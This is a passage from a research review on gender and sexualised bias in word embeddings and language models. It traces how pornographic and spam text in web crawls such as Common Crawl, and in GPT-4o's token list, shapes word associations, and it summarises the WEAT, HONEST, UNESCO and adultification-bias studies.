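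The word lists fit the simpler explanation rather well. "Movies", "pics", "galleries" and "webcam" are words one would expect in the menus and captions of a pornographic site, and they don't refer to women. If ordinary English sexualised women in general, "woman" and "lady" would be obvious candidates for the obscene group, but they are grouped with words for nurses and mothers. This isn't conclusive, because k-means puts each word in only one group, so "woman" could still be closer to obscene words than "man" is.

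But an excess of pornography cannot explain why its labels are "girl", "Mom", "Wife" and "Teen", with no similar set for men. The explanation must lie in how pornography itself describes people, and here the authors' account is more convincing. The kitchen and fashion groups also suggest that gender stereotypes in the crawl extend well beyond pornographic pages.

The two explanations are compatible because the share of pornography in the sample affects how far the vectors move, and the vocabulary of pornography affects which vectors move.

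### Searches that start elsewhere

*What are the biases in my word embedding?* (Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) avoids the circularity of using "girl" as a reference word by starting from first names in United States birth records. The study's program sorted the names into twelve groups by their vectors, without any information about gender or race. It also sorted 30,000 common lower-case words into 64 topics, then picked from each topic the three words most strongly tied to each group of names.

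To check whether the links could be due to chance, the researchers rotated the word vectors at random 10,000 times while keeping the names fixed, and counted how often a random rotation gave an equally strong link. They also asked crowd workers in the United States which names are stereotypically linked to each set of words, and how offensive the link was.

In GloVe, the links that workers rated most offensive included "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile", which the program had linked to a group of names that is 89% female. In fastText, it linked "busty" and "maid" to a group of names that is 93% female and 64% Hispanic. This is better evidence about fastText than anything in the 2022 study, and it shows that women's names can acquire sexualised associations. Pornographic sites often list performers by first name, which might be enough to cause these associations.

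Swinger and colleagues also tested word2vec vectors trained on Google News. The most offensive links in these vectors concerned crime and immigration, with terms such as "drug trafficking" and "aggravated assault". This fits the sampling explanation, which predicts that vectors trained on news instead of web pages will get their worst associations from crime reports. Some sexual terms still appeared. "Stripper" and "hooker" were both linked to a group of names that is 85% female, but "hooker" was in a topic of sports words next to "footy", where it probably means the rugby position.

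Only part of this output matches human stereotypes. The crowd's most common choice matched the program's 48% of the time for GloVe, compared with 72% for the news vectors and 80% for fastText. The crowd chose from about eight groups of names on average, so these rates are well above chance. But many of the GloVe links may be quirks of the vectors that no human reader would recognise.

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings across Domains*, Chaloner and Maldonado (2019) compared different kinds of text more directly by running five standard WEAT comparisons on vectors from news, Twitter, biomedical papers and GAP, a small set of Wikipedia passages with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. A positive score means that the vectors follow the stereotype, for example by associating career words with men and family words with women. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

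| | news | Twitter | biomedical | GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| career or family | 1.37* | 1.31* | 0.67 | 1.44* |
| maths or arts | 1.02* | 0.65 | −1.20 | 1.04 |
| science or arts | 1.25* | 0.74 | −0.37 | 0.71 |
| intelligence or appearance | 0.98* | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.64 |
| strength or weakness | 0.89* | 0.20 | 0.72* | 0.77* |

The biomedical column shows results for vectors trained with a window of 30 words. With a window of two, none of the five biomedical results was significant. The GAP results are not very reliable because the GAP vectors have a small vocabulary, which lacks 39 of the 50 words for intelligence and appearance.

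None of the five comparisons concerns sexual content, but they show that the source of the text can greatly change an association or even reverse it. They also give reason not to assume that edited text is safe, because only the news vectors had a significant result in every row.

Chaloner and Maldonado then looked for kinds of bias that nobody had thought to test. Their program sorted each vocabulary into groups (3,000 for Twitter) and listed the most male and most female words in each. In one Twitter group, the female list has a hashtag offering free nudes, and the male list has basketball and football hashtags. Much of the rest is harmless, including many lists of people's names.

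They tested these groups with WEAT to validate them, and every group passed with a p-value below 0.001. The average scores were between 1.67 and 1.89, close to the maximum of 2. These results do very little to validate the groups, because the program had picked the words by their gender scores, so a test of the same scores was bound to succeed. Even the biomedical vectors, which had shown almost no bias on the standard comparisons, averaged 1.88. The 2022 study avoids this mistake because it selected words by gender and then looked at which topics they formed.

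### Do association tests measure bias?

*Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) calls WEAT arguably the most popular benchmark for bias in word vectors. WEAT has attracted steady criticism. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) advises treating WEAT results "with a grain of salt", citing a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that the test systematically overestimates bias.

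The formula can produce a large score from a trivial difference. With one target word in each set, d is always 2 or −2 unless the two words tie exactly, because the standard deviation is then half the difference between them. Longer lists reduce this problem, and SC-WEAT requires at least eight words in each reference list, but a large effect size still doesn't mean a large difference in the underlying cosines.

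Word frequency is a more serious objection to the 2022 study. Valentini and colleagues, whose shuffling experiment produced gender scores from meaningless text, used the same sixteen reference words as that study. They also checked a published set of GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news. In those vectors, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned towards men and rarer words towards women, with medium to large effects. They suspect this happens because the reference words differ in frequency. In English Wikipedia, "he" appears 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million.

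The frequency effect casts doubt on one of the 2022 study's main findings. Caliskan and colleagues report that 77% of the 1,000 most frequent words are closer to men's words than to women's, compared with 65% of the top 10,000 and 55% of the top 100,000. They interpret this as a masculine default in online English. But the frequency effect would also produce such a decline, regardless of the text's content. Valentini and colleagues didn't test the 840-billion-token vectors, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

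This criticism applies less to the sexual groups. Word frequency could have helped put some explicit words on the female list, but it can't explain why "webcam" and "pics" were grouped with them and "teaspoon" was not.

Valentini and colleagues prefer a score based on PMI for this reason. However, this score captures only links between words that occur near each other, so it misses links through shared neighbours. It also requires the original text, so anyone who has only the published GloVe vectors cannot compute it.

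Another complaint is that the results depend on which reference words a researcher chooses. Rozado (2020), in *Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, tested this on seven published sets of vectors, including the large GloVe set. He measured which groups of people lie closer to positive or negative words, then repeated the analysis 500 times, each time leaving out a random quarter of the reference words. The results barely changed. Removing half or three quarters often weakened the associations but rarely reversed them. This is reassuring about word lists in general, but it doesn't replace a rerun without "girl", because Rozado tested averages over thousands of positive and negative words.

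In most of the seven sets, positive words lean towards women on average and negative words towards men. Rozado argues that researchers have underreported associations that are unfavourable to men, and he doubts that "bias" is a good name for so many different patterns. The 2022 study also found a slight link between female words and pleasantness, with a correlation of 0.07 in GloVe. Both results are consistent with the sexual groups. Word vectors can associate women with positive words overall and still place "girl" beside slurs, because a hundred or so obscene words hardly affect an average over thousands.

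Vectors can also change from one training run to the next, because training begins from random numbers. Caliskan and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison by Wendlandt and colleagues in which GloVe's nearest neighbours were more stable than those of two other methods. They also cite work by Brunet and colleagues showing that rare words in GloVe are the most sensitive to changes in the training text. Both points favour the finding about "girl", a common word, over findings about rarer ones. But the 2022 groups come from a single published set of vectors, and k-means usually has a random starting point too. Nobody can retrain the vectors exactly without the original text, but running k-means again with different starting points would be easy and would show how often "webcam" stays in the same group.

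The most recent criticism is that in some models nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction, so any two words look similar and small distortions can obscure real differences. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors and found 0.19 in a smaller GloVe set, 0.82 in BERT and 0.997 in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They corrected for this by subtracting the average vector and rescaling the results so that they spread equally in every direction, then reran ten standard WEAT comparisons on seven models.

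Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. In GPT-2, the score comparing musical instruments with weapons went from −0.87, which would mean that weapons are more pleasant, to a plausible 1.05. GloVe's results changed much less, with only one comparison in ten gaining or losing significance. Its score for associating men with careers and women with families fell only from 1.72 to 1.63. This objection therefore barely weakens findings about GloVe, but it is a good reason to distrust uncorrected scores from contextual models.

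### Newer models

Many current systems use text-embedding models, which are contextual models that turn a whole passage into one vector, for example to match questions with documents in a search engine. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, ran WEAT on two of these models, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen3 family. Using the standard lists of gender words, they found effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for vocabulary from job advertisements. WEAT can therefore detect gender associations in recent models as well as in vectors from the 2010s. Because the study tested recruitment vocabulary, it isn't direct evidence about the sexual meanings of "girl" or "webcam".

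Repeating the 2022 study on a model such as BERT would require choosing sentences to put the words in, which was unnecessary with GloVe. Ono and colleagues gave each word in BERT a single vector by averaging over up to 20 Wikipedia sentences that contained it. For "webcam", that method would mostly capture the encyclopaedic use and could miss a pornographic association that the model had learned. Testing the word alone would give that association more chance to appear, but would reveal little about how the model handles ordinary sentences. A fair retest would need both methods, along with matched words such as "boy" and "printer".

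## Word counts in web training data, pornography and everyday English

The sexual groups in GloVe could come from a lopsided sample of text (representation bias) or from prejudice in the society that wrote the text (historical bias). Suresh and Guttag (2019) draw this distinction for machine learning in general in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*.

Adding data can correct some biases but not others, as an example of two colleagues illustrates. One builds a program to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She adds more women's records, and the program improves. The other builds a program to rate job applicants and finds that it marks women down. He also adds more women's records, but nothing changes because the program learned from unfair human ratings.

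In principle, a similar test applies to words. If adding ordinary text about webcams would move "webcam" away from obscene words, the sample caused the association. If ordinary text about girls also dwells on looks and sex, adding more of it would do little to weaken the sexual associations of "girl". Suresh and Guttag illustrate historical bias with word vectors that tie "nurse" to women. Historical bias explains that association well, but it doesn't explain "webcam", because there is no old prejudice about webcams.

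Whether a sample of text is lopsided depends on what it is compared with, and the right comparison isn't obvious. For software that has to handle English in general, it makes sense to compare the training data with English in general rather than with web traffic. A sample of the web weighted by visits might contain more pornography than Common Crawl does. *Living in the Hub* (Bitsikokos, 2024), a master's thesis about the pornographic video site Pornhub, cites an estimate of 2.6 billion visits to the site in a month, against 1.4 billion for Netflix. But people visit Pornhub for the videos, and hardly anyone would choose the captions as a sample of English.

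### How much of the web text is pornographic

Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in the Common Crawl release of late 2020. After they filtered by language, 5.8 million pages remained. They drew up a list of words and phrases from adult websites and counted the pages that contained them. They also had a program score how much each page resembled good-quality writing, and compared the best and worst thirds:

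| sexual terms on the page | all pages | best third | worst third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% |
| 3 or more | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% |
| 10 or more | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% |

A page with one such term may be a news report or medical advice, while a page with ten is harder to explain innocently. The pornographic share therefore probably lies between 0.7% and 2.4%, but the method has obvious gaps. A list drawn from adult sites may include ordinary words that those sites happen to use a lot, and it will miss pages that rely on euphemisms. Luccioni and Viviano found no other method for sexual text against which to check theirs. (One of the addresses they flagged belongs to an escort site and ends in ".webcam", which has been available as an ending like ".com".)

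The last two columns show that pages with three or more sexual terms were seven times as common in the lowest-quality third as in the best. FastText's makers discarded low-quality text, so they may well have trained their vectors on less pornography than GloVe's makers did, even though they did not set out to remove it.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) replaced the word list with a language model, GPT-4o, which read a million pages from each of Common Crawl and two cleaned-up collections derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They told the model to distinguish pages that discuss a harmful subject from pages that are harmful themselves, so that a clinical guide to sexual health would not count as pornography. Harmful pages made up 2.1% to 4.1% of the text. Those figures also include hate, misinformation, crime and self-harm, so the sexual share must be lower.

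To check the method, two experts labelled 491 pages and classed 41 as harmful sexual pages. GPT-4o found 87% of these, and 89% of the pages it flagged were flagged correctly. It missed about five pages and wrongly flagged about as many. This is a good result, but the error rates are uncertain with only 41 examples.

People can also read samples of the data. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues organised such an audit of web-crawled datasets in many languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a similar audit of cleaned web text in 22 languages. Speakers of each language read 50 random documents from each of four groups of crawls and marked any that looked pornographic. For most languages, they marked between 0% and 3% of the documents.

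Human readers make fewer obvious mistakes than word lists, but they can check only small samples. If 4 documents out of 200 are pornographic, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 5%. The HPLT team found no significant difference between crawls from 2012–2014 and those from 2017–2020, but with 50 documents in each group, only a very large difference would have been significant.

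Audits using a word list, a language model and human readers all suggest that at most a few per cent of pages are pornographic. The earlier PMI calculations showed that a share this size can be enough to shift a word's meaning. But those calculations use the share of word pairs, not pages, and the audits count a page with one video and a ten-word caption the same as a page that lists a thousand titles.

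An average can also hide large differences between parts of a collection. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an automated audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, another collection of cleaned web text. Several of the slices the audit singled out were adult spam. FineWeb2's makers had already marked pages that matched a list of profanities but left those pages in.

### Spam in Chinese training text

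Chinese web text contains far more of this material. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined the February crawl of each year from 2021 to 2026. They sampled 1% of the Chinese text, used a program to find the character sequences that recur most often, and had a language model sort these into categories with the help of web searches. The model's categories matched expert labels 97% of the time.

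| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult content | 24.7% | 54.5% | 55.9% | 28.0% | 30.5% | 68.7% |

These percentages cover only sequences of three or more Chinese characters. Most everyday Chinese words have one or two, so the total leaves out much ordinary writing but includes the long stock phrases of spam. The figures therefore do not mean that two thirds of Chinese web pages are pornographic.

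This choice may have a very large effect. In the audit, spam and other unwanted content made up 25.4% of mC4, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl. In an earlier study, members of the same group checked mC4 phrase by phrase and found such content in 2.14% of the Chinese text. The most likely reason for the gap is that the two studies count different things.

The year-to-year changes are more reliable than the levels because the method stayed the same. The adult share halved between 2023 and 2024 and more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. This is probably because spam sites came and went or the crawler happened to find more of them, since Chinese usage can't have changed that much in twelve months. Word vectors trained on a single crawl, as fastText's were, therefore depend partly on which sites that crawl happened to include.

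The most common spam phrases include ordinary words with a second use. "Old driver" is a Chinese euphemism for someone who knows where to find pornography, and it appears among the unwanted phrases in at least 8 of the 11 open collections that Zhang and colleagues audited. Harmless words can also become spam in combination. The words for "Philippines" and "apply for a PhD" together form the name of a gambling brand, but a list of bad words would not catch either one on its own.

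### What a model's token list reveals

AI companies seldom publish their training text, but a model's list of tokens can reveal some of what that text contains. Language models process text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list that a program compiles before training. The program starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often. A long phrase gets its own token only if it is very common in the text the program works from, and more common phrases tend to enter the list earlier.

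Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, applied this reasoning to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The model's token list has over 1,600 entries with three or more Chinese characters. A panel of six experts judged that 773 of them, or 46.6%, were spam or otherwise out of place in normal Chinese. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. One adult entry translates as "green grass", which is also the name of a pornographic app.

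The lists of other models look very different from GPT-4o's. The researchers' automatic detector found six adult entries in the list that DeepSeek used for its V3 and R1 models and one in the list for Alibaba's Qwen models. Both companies' models handle Chinese well, so if the language itself were responsible, their lists should resemble GPT-4o's. The contrast is good evidence that the difference comes from how the text was selected.

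The study's estimates of how much spam went into GPT-4o are less certain. The researchers fitted a formula that converts an entry's position in the list into a frequency, then tested it on mC4, where they could check the result. The formula gave 3.13%, overestimating the true figure of 2.14% by almost half. For GPT-4o, they estimate that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress, whose name has its own entry, make up about 0.5% of the Chinese training text.

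As a test, they mixed such pages into the Pile, an open training collection, at a rate of 0.5% and compiled a new list. The actress's name ranked 181,497th, close to its rank of 185,946th in GPT-4o's list. This shows the estimate is possible. But the Pile is mostly English, so the experiment is an imperfect test of a claim about the Chinese part of a collection, and only OpenAI could confirm the figure.

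The study's claim that the actress's name appears about 2.6 times as often as a polite Chinese word for "hello" needs correcting. The study's formula estimates frequency from an entry's position in the list, and these two entries are close together, so their estimates should be almost equal before the formula multiplies by length. The name has five characters and the greeting has two, so most of the 2.6 seems to come from the difference in length.

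A token list also may not match the text the model was trained on, because developers can compile the list from one body of text and train the model on another, or clean the text in between. Zhang and colleagues found signs of such a mismatch. When they asked GPT-4o to repeat one of the unwanted phrases, it succeeded 54% of the time, against 96% for normal phrases. They suggest that the phrases appeared in the model's early training but not in the later stages. A token list is therefore direct evidence of the text used to compile it, but only indirect evidence of what the finished model associates with a word.

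### The vocabulary of pornographic sites

The amount of pornography can't explain which words it affects. For that, Mach (2022), in *Smitten by the Written*, is more useful. Mach collected 16,979 titles of the most-viewed videos on Pornhub in November 2018, a total of 108,572 words, and ranked the 100 commonest. Here are some of those with an everyday meaning:

| word | rank | occurrences |
|---|---|---|
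| teen | 6 | 1,575 |
| black | 14 | 877 |
| girl | joint 15 | 867 |
| blonde | 22 | 739 |
| mom | 26 | 619 |
| amateur | 41 | 431 |
| wife | 43 | 416 |
| Asian | joint 57 | 289 |
| ebony | 76 | 231 |
| mature | 86 | 209 |

"Teen" occurs more often in these titles than "the". Six of the ten words ("teen", "girl", "blonde", "mom", "ebony" and "mature") appeared in some form in the two sexual groups that Caliskan and colleagues found in GloVe. "Asian" and "Wife" also appeared in those groups.

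Mach then counted the words that describe people's roles. Words for women or girls occurred 16,674 times and words for men or boys 2,321 times, a ratio of about seven to one. "Girl" occurred 867 times and "boy" 85 times. The titles rarely mention men, which fits the lack of a sexual group among the male-associated words in GloVe. Mach attributes the imbalance to a mostly male audience.

The imbalance would probably be smaller in a broader sample. Bitsikokos notes that Pornhub keeps most gay videos on a separate version of the site, where "boy" might well rank higher. Mach's titles are also the most-viewed ones on a single site, not a random selection.

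In GloVe, "Mom" appears among profanities but "mom" does not. Caliskan and colleagues guessed that this is because capitalised words come from titles. Pornographic sites do write titles with every word capitalised. So many of the titles in Mach's work were written this way that his grammar software misread them, and he had to convert everything to lower case. However, his titles are from four years after GloVe's release.

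Categories repeat the same words even more than titles do, because uploaders choose them from a fixed list and the same label appears on thousands of pages. In Bitsikokos's collection of 321,619 Pornhub videos, "Amateur" and "Teen" are both among the 20 most common categories. "Webcam" is also a category, so on this site the word names a genre as well as a device. When Bitsikokos trained word vectors on the categories alone, treating each video's labels as a sentence, "Webcam" was grouped with labels for videos of women on their own.

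Pornography sites also label videos by nationality and ethnicity. *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 5.4 million videos from another site, xHamster. Of the site's 981 categories, 182 are nationalities, and about a third of the videos carry exactly one of them. The researchers looked for words that are frequent in each nationality's titles but uncommon in those of other nationalities. "Hijab" and "muslim" are among the top 20 for videos labelled "Saudi", and titles in the Indian group often use "bhabi", a Hindi word for a sister-in-law. Everyday words in other languages can therefore come to appear alongside sexual words, as "girl" does in English.

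Most videos on xHamster have no nationality label. Chandio and colleagues interpret this to mean that uploaders treat some performers as the default and label only the others. Mach makes a similar point about race, noting that white performers more often go unlabelled. If they are right, a word such as "Asian" appears in pornographic text because somebody thought it worth mentioning, and the vector for "Asian" picks up sexual associations from that text.

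### How labels multiply

The words used on these sites carry more weight than the number of videos would suggest, because of how uploaders title and tag them. Chandio and colleagues report that uploaders often repost an existing video with a new title and tags. Some add many tags that have little to do with the video, a practice known as tag-spamming. Both practices put the same few words in front of more people searching.

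Short titles also affect the counts. Mach's average about seven words, and GloVe normally counts neighbours up to ten words away on each side. If a crawler saves a page of thumbnails as one run of text, GloVe will count a word near the middle of one title as a neighbour of words in the titles before and after it. "Girl" can then co-occur with an obscene word from a different video's title.

Spam also puts these words on pages outside pornographic sites. Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a Chinese news page in mC4 with a normal article but gambling terms filling the top and bottom of the page, one of which appears 67 times. Such text is written for search engines rather than readers. An audit that labels whole pages could easily label this one as news, while a program that counts co-occurrences would count every repetition.

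Spammers also change their vocabulary. In the 2026 audit, adult phrases carried over from one year to the next much less than ordinary phrases did. The audit suggests that sites reappear under new names after the authorities block them. The phrases that last are generic ones such as "watch online", which also has an innocent use.

### "Girl" and "boy" in books and newspapers

Studies of everyday English can show how "girl" is used in text with little or no pornography. In *The company women and men keep*, Gesuato (2003) compared "girl", "boy", "woman" and "man" in a large collection of British and American books and British newspapers. She looked at collocates, words that occur near another word more often than chance predicts, and then read samples of the sentences.

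"Girl" and "boy" often appeared with many of the same words, such as "little", "young" and "teenage". But adjectives for beauty, such as "pretty" and "lovely", appeared with "girl" four times as often as with "boy", while adjectives for intelligence appeared with "boy" three times as often as with "girl". "Girl" also often appeared with "married", "lover" and "pregnant", which suggests that writers often use the word for adults.

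Gesuato also read up to 120 possessive phrases for each word, such as "the girl's dress" or "the boy's bicycle". The table gives the approximate share that concerned looks, love or sex. (Her categories differ slightly from row to row, and the figures for "girl" and "boy" include clothing.)

| | female word | male word |
|---|---|---|
| girl / boy | 26% | 3% |
| girls / boys | 10% | 0% |
| woman / man | 23% | 7% |
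| women / men | 4% | 15% |

The gap between "girl" (about 31 phrases) and "boy" (3 or 4) is too large to be an accident of sampling. It is also evidence of historical bias, since publishers and newspaper editors had approved nearly all of this text. In the last row, however, the gap goes the other way, so English does not associate every word for women with looks and sex more than the matching word for men.

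These numbers call for caution because the samples are small and one researcher decided which phrases belonged in which category. Newspapers also have their own distortions. "Raped", "murdered" and "killed" are among the significant collocates of "girl", which reflects what makes the news more than the lives of most girls.

English words for women have a long history of acquiring sexual meanings. In her 1975 essay *The Semantic Derogation of Woman*, the linguist Muriel Schulz argued that neutral words for women tend to become insulting and often end up as sexual slurs, while the matching words for men mostly do not. "Hussy" began as a form of "housewife", "mistress" was once the counterpart of "master", and "girl" used to mean a child of either sex.

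Schulz's examples are persuasive, but a list of examples can't establish how common the pattern is, and some words for men have also taken on negative meanings, such as "knave," which once meant a boy. She also describes changes in what speakers mean by a word, which would appear in any fair sample of later English. A sexualized vector for "Mom" need not reflect such a change, since readers still understand "my mom called" in its ordinary sense.

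### Which words owe their associations to pornography

Pornography is a much better explanation for "webcam" and "pics". Neither word describes a person, and "webcam" is a standard label on a major pornographic site. The evidence for "pics" and "gallery" is weaker because the studies by Mach, Bitsikokos and Chandio and colleagues all cover video sites. Counting the two words in captions on picture sites would be a simple check.

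Both sources influence "girl", but in different ways. Books and newspapers use "girl" near "pretty", "lovely" and "married", so a vector trained on such text should lie near words for beauty and romance. GloVe has a group of female-leaning words about beauty and appearance, but "girl" is not in it. The word lies among obscene terms instead, and since everyday English as Gesuato describes it contains few of those, something else must have moved it there.

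A comparison with "woman" also suggests that everyday usage doesn't decide how GloVe groups these words. GloVe places "woman" with "nurse" and "pregnancy", apart from "girl", even though the two words are tied to looks and sex almost equally in Gesuato's possessive phrases, at 23% for "woman" and 26% for "girl". Their counts differ much more in Mach's titles, where "girl" appears 867 times and "woman" only 92. "Mom" and "mother" show the same pattern, with 619 uses against 112, and "mother" is also in GloVe's health group.

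A word's frequency in the titles doesn't always match its group. "Sister" occurs 218 times in the titles, more than twice as often as "woman", yet lower-case "sister" is in the health and relationships group. Family stories and obituaries probably place "sister" beside other words often enough to outweigh the titles. A word's position depends on how common it is in pornography relative to all other text, and title counts don't measure its use in that other text.

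If 1% of the words in a collection came from pornographic titles like Mach's, each million words would include 10,000 from such titles. Those 10,000 words would contain "teen" about 135 times, "girl" 74 times, "amateur" 37 times and "mature" 18 times. If "teen" appeared fewer than 135 times in the other 990,000 words, most of its uses in the collection would be pornographic.

"Girl" is common enough in fiction and news that its ordinary uses almost certainly outnumber 74 in a million words. "Teen" is a much rarer word, and its ordinary uses may not reach 135. Pornography could therefore supply the main use of "teen" in such a collection but only a minority use of "girl". (The assumption of 1% is generous if pornographic pages contain a lot of text besides titles, and too low if they consist mainly of lists.)

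A direct count would be better than this sum. Researchers could label the pornographic pages in one crawl and report what fraction of all occurrences of "girl", "teen" and "webcam" are on those pages. None of the studies above does this, although the audits and the word counts each supply part of the method. Training one set of word vectors with the pornographic pages and another without them would then show how much of each association depends on those pages.

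Even that experiment would not separate the two kinds of bias completely, because pornography and everyday English influence each other. Everyday English already used "girl" for grown women before pornographic titles did. Chandio and colleagues argue that terms once confined to pornography have also gradually entered mainstream speech, though they don't measure how far this has gone. Where this has happened, even a sample with no pornographic pages would contain the sexual use, and removing that use would make the sample a less accurate record of English.

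## Prompting experiments on language models

Researchers can also find out what a language model associates with a word by giving it the start of a sentence and reading how it continues. They write two prompts that differ in a single word, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", and collect many continuations of each because the model's output is usually partly random. Everything else stays fixed, so a consistent difference between the two sets must come from that word.

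Researchers have to decide which continuations count as sexual or demeaning, and some of the results depend heavily on how they decide. They have used human judges, counts of adjectives, lists of offensive words and multiple-choice answers.

### Early tests, 2019 to 2022

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Sheng, Chang and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about a person's work and five about reputation, such as "was known for". They inserted "the woman", "the man" and phrases for four other groups. For each group and type of opening, they collected 500 continuations from the small version of GPT-2.

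Ordinary software for detecting positive and negative language was little help with the scoring because it rates "worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore had people rate a sample of sentences for "regard", meaning how good or bad an impression each sentence gives of the person. They trained a classifier on about 200 of these ratings, and it matched human ratings nearly 80% of the time on a test set of only 30 sentences.

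When GPT-2 completed sentences about work, its continuations were more negative for women than for men, and they often gave the woman's job as "prostitute". When the sentences were about reputation, the continuations were more negative for men. An older Google model trained on news text showed smaller gaps between groups. The difference in training text may explain this, but the two models also differ in design.

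OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-3, reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model. GPT-3 generated 800 outputs for each of several prompts, such as "She was very" and "He would be described as". A program then picked out the descriptive words most skewed towards one pronoun. The top ten for "she" include "beautiful" (158 times), "gorgeous" (28), "naughty" (12), "petite" (10) and "tight" (10). The top ten for "he" include "personable" (22), "large" (16) and "lazy" (14).

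These counts are good evidence that GPT-3's outputs focused on women's looks, but much weaker evidence that they sexualised women. There were at least 1,600 outputs about "she", and fewer than 1% contained "naughty". The paper doesn't print the sentences, so "tight" could describe almost anything.

Google repeated the procedure on its own model a year later, and *GLaM* (2021) reports that "pretty" was the word most associated with "she" and was not among the top ten for "he". But lists of the most skewed words leave out the words that the two genders share. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) compared the 100 most common adjectives for each gender in another large model and found that almost 80 were on both lists.

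### HONEST

Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy (2021), in *HONEST*, built a test specifically for hurtful completions. They combined 15 sentence openings with 28 words for people, 14 female and 14 male, among them "woman", "girl" and "boys". That makes 420 prompts in each of six languages. They took the 20 likeliest completions of each prompt from models of the BERT and GPT-2 types, and looked up the words in HurtLex, a dictionary of offensive terms sorted by category. The overall score is

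HONEST = number of hurtful completions / (number of prompts × 20)

The largest gaps between women and men included the category for prostitution:

| completions with a word for prostitution | male prompts | female prompts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT type, English | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| BERT type, French | 0.9% | 8.7% |
| GPT-2 type, English | 2.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 type, French | 3.4% | 17.4% |
| average over all languages and both types | 1.4% | 8.7% |

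The last row is one source of the study's best-known finding, that completions about women refer to sexual promiscuity 9% of the time. A second category, words for female genitals, also averaged about 9% for women, compared with 3% for men.

The rates are less reliable than the gaps between women and men. The test counts a BERT model's twentieth choice as heavily as its first, although a user might see only the first. A GPT-2 continuation is counted if it contains even one listed word, so longer texts score worse. The dictionary also seems to produce false alarms. In English, 19.5% of GPT-2's completions about men and 17.4% of those about women contained a term from the category for male genitals, most likely because the list includes everyday words with a slang sense. These false alarms affect both genders, so comparing women with men removes much of the problem.

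The dictionary also misses some hurtful expressions because its word list has gaps, according to the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025). *FairBelief* (2024) reran the same prompts on several families of models, including the newer BLOOM and Vicuna, and again found more hurtful completions for female terms than for male ones.

### UNESCO's comparison of three models

In March 2024 UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, published tests of GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, then used in the free version of ChatGPT. According to The Star's *International Women’s Day* (2024), the models linked women's names with "home" and "children" and men's with "business" and "salary". They often cast women as prostitutes, cooks or domestic servants and men as teachers, lawyers and doctors. IRCAI's *New Report Highlights Urgent Need for Addressing Gender Bias in AI Systems* (2024), an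 announcement from the study's co-publisher, attributes sexist or misogynistic text only to "certain" models.

GPT-3.5 was the least biased of the three. It differed from the others in both its training text and the training OpenAI gave it afterwards, so it's unclear from the ranking what made it less biased.

In *AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*, Carmo (2026) reports UN Women's statement that when models completed sentences beginning with a person's gender, about one in five completions were sexist or misogynistic. The article doesn't name the models or the study, so the figure may describe models that were already several years old.

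The association between women and looks persisted in ChatGPT. *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages* (2024) reversed the usual design by giving the model a description and having it choose the gender. ChatGPT had to choose "he" or "she" for a sentence about the most beautiful, clever or otherwise remarkable person the speaker had ever seen. The study used 108 descriptive words and repeated each prompt ten times, for a total of 1,080 prompts per language. In English, Chinese and Japanese, ChatGPT chose "she" far more often than "he" for words about appearance. A forced choice can exaggerate the association, though, because a model with only a slight preference still has to pick one pronoun.

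### Adultification bias: ratings

Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older, more sexually experienced and more to blame than White girls of the same age. Psychologists have documented it in people. *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (Castleman and Korolova, 2025) tested AI models for it between November 2024 and April 2025.

They began with direct questions, such as how defiant Black girls are on a scale from 1 to 5, and put each question to seven models 50 times. Seven traits related to adultification: not needing protection, being a danger to others, and being innocent, sassy, defiant, mature or intimate. The table gives the average rating over these traits:

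| | Black girls | White girls | Asian girls | Latina girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.79 | 2.06 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.67 | 3.35 | 3.28 | 3.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.35 | 3.48 | 3.61 | 3.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.66 | 3.70 | 3.83 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 4.83 | 3.12 | 3.65 | 3.72 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.50 | 3.19 | 3.25 | 3.06 |
| GPT-4o | 1.83 | 2.42 | 2.23 | 3.03 |

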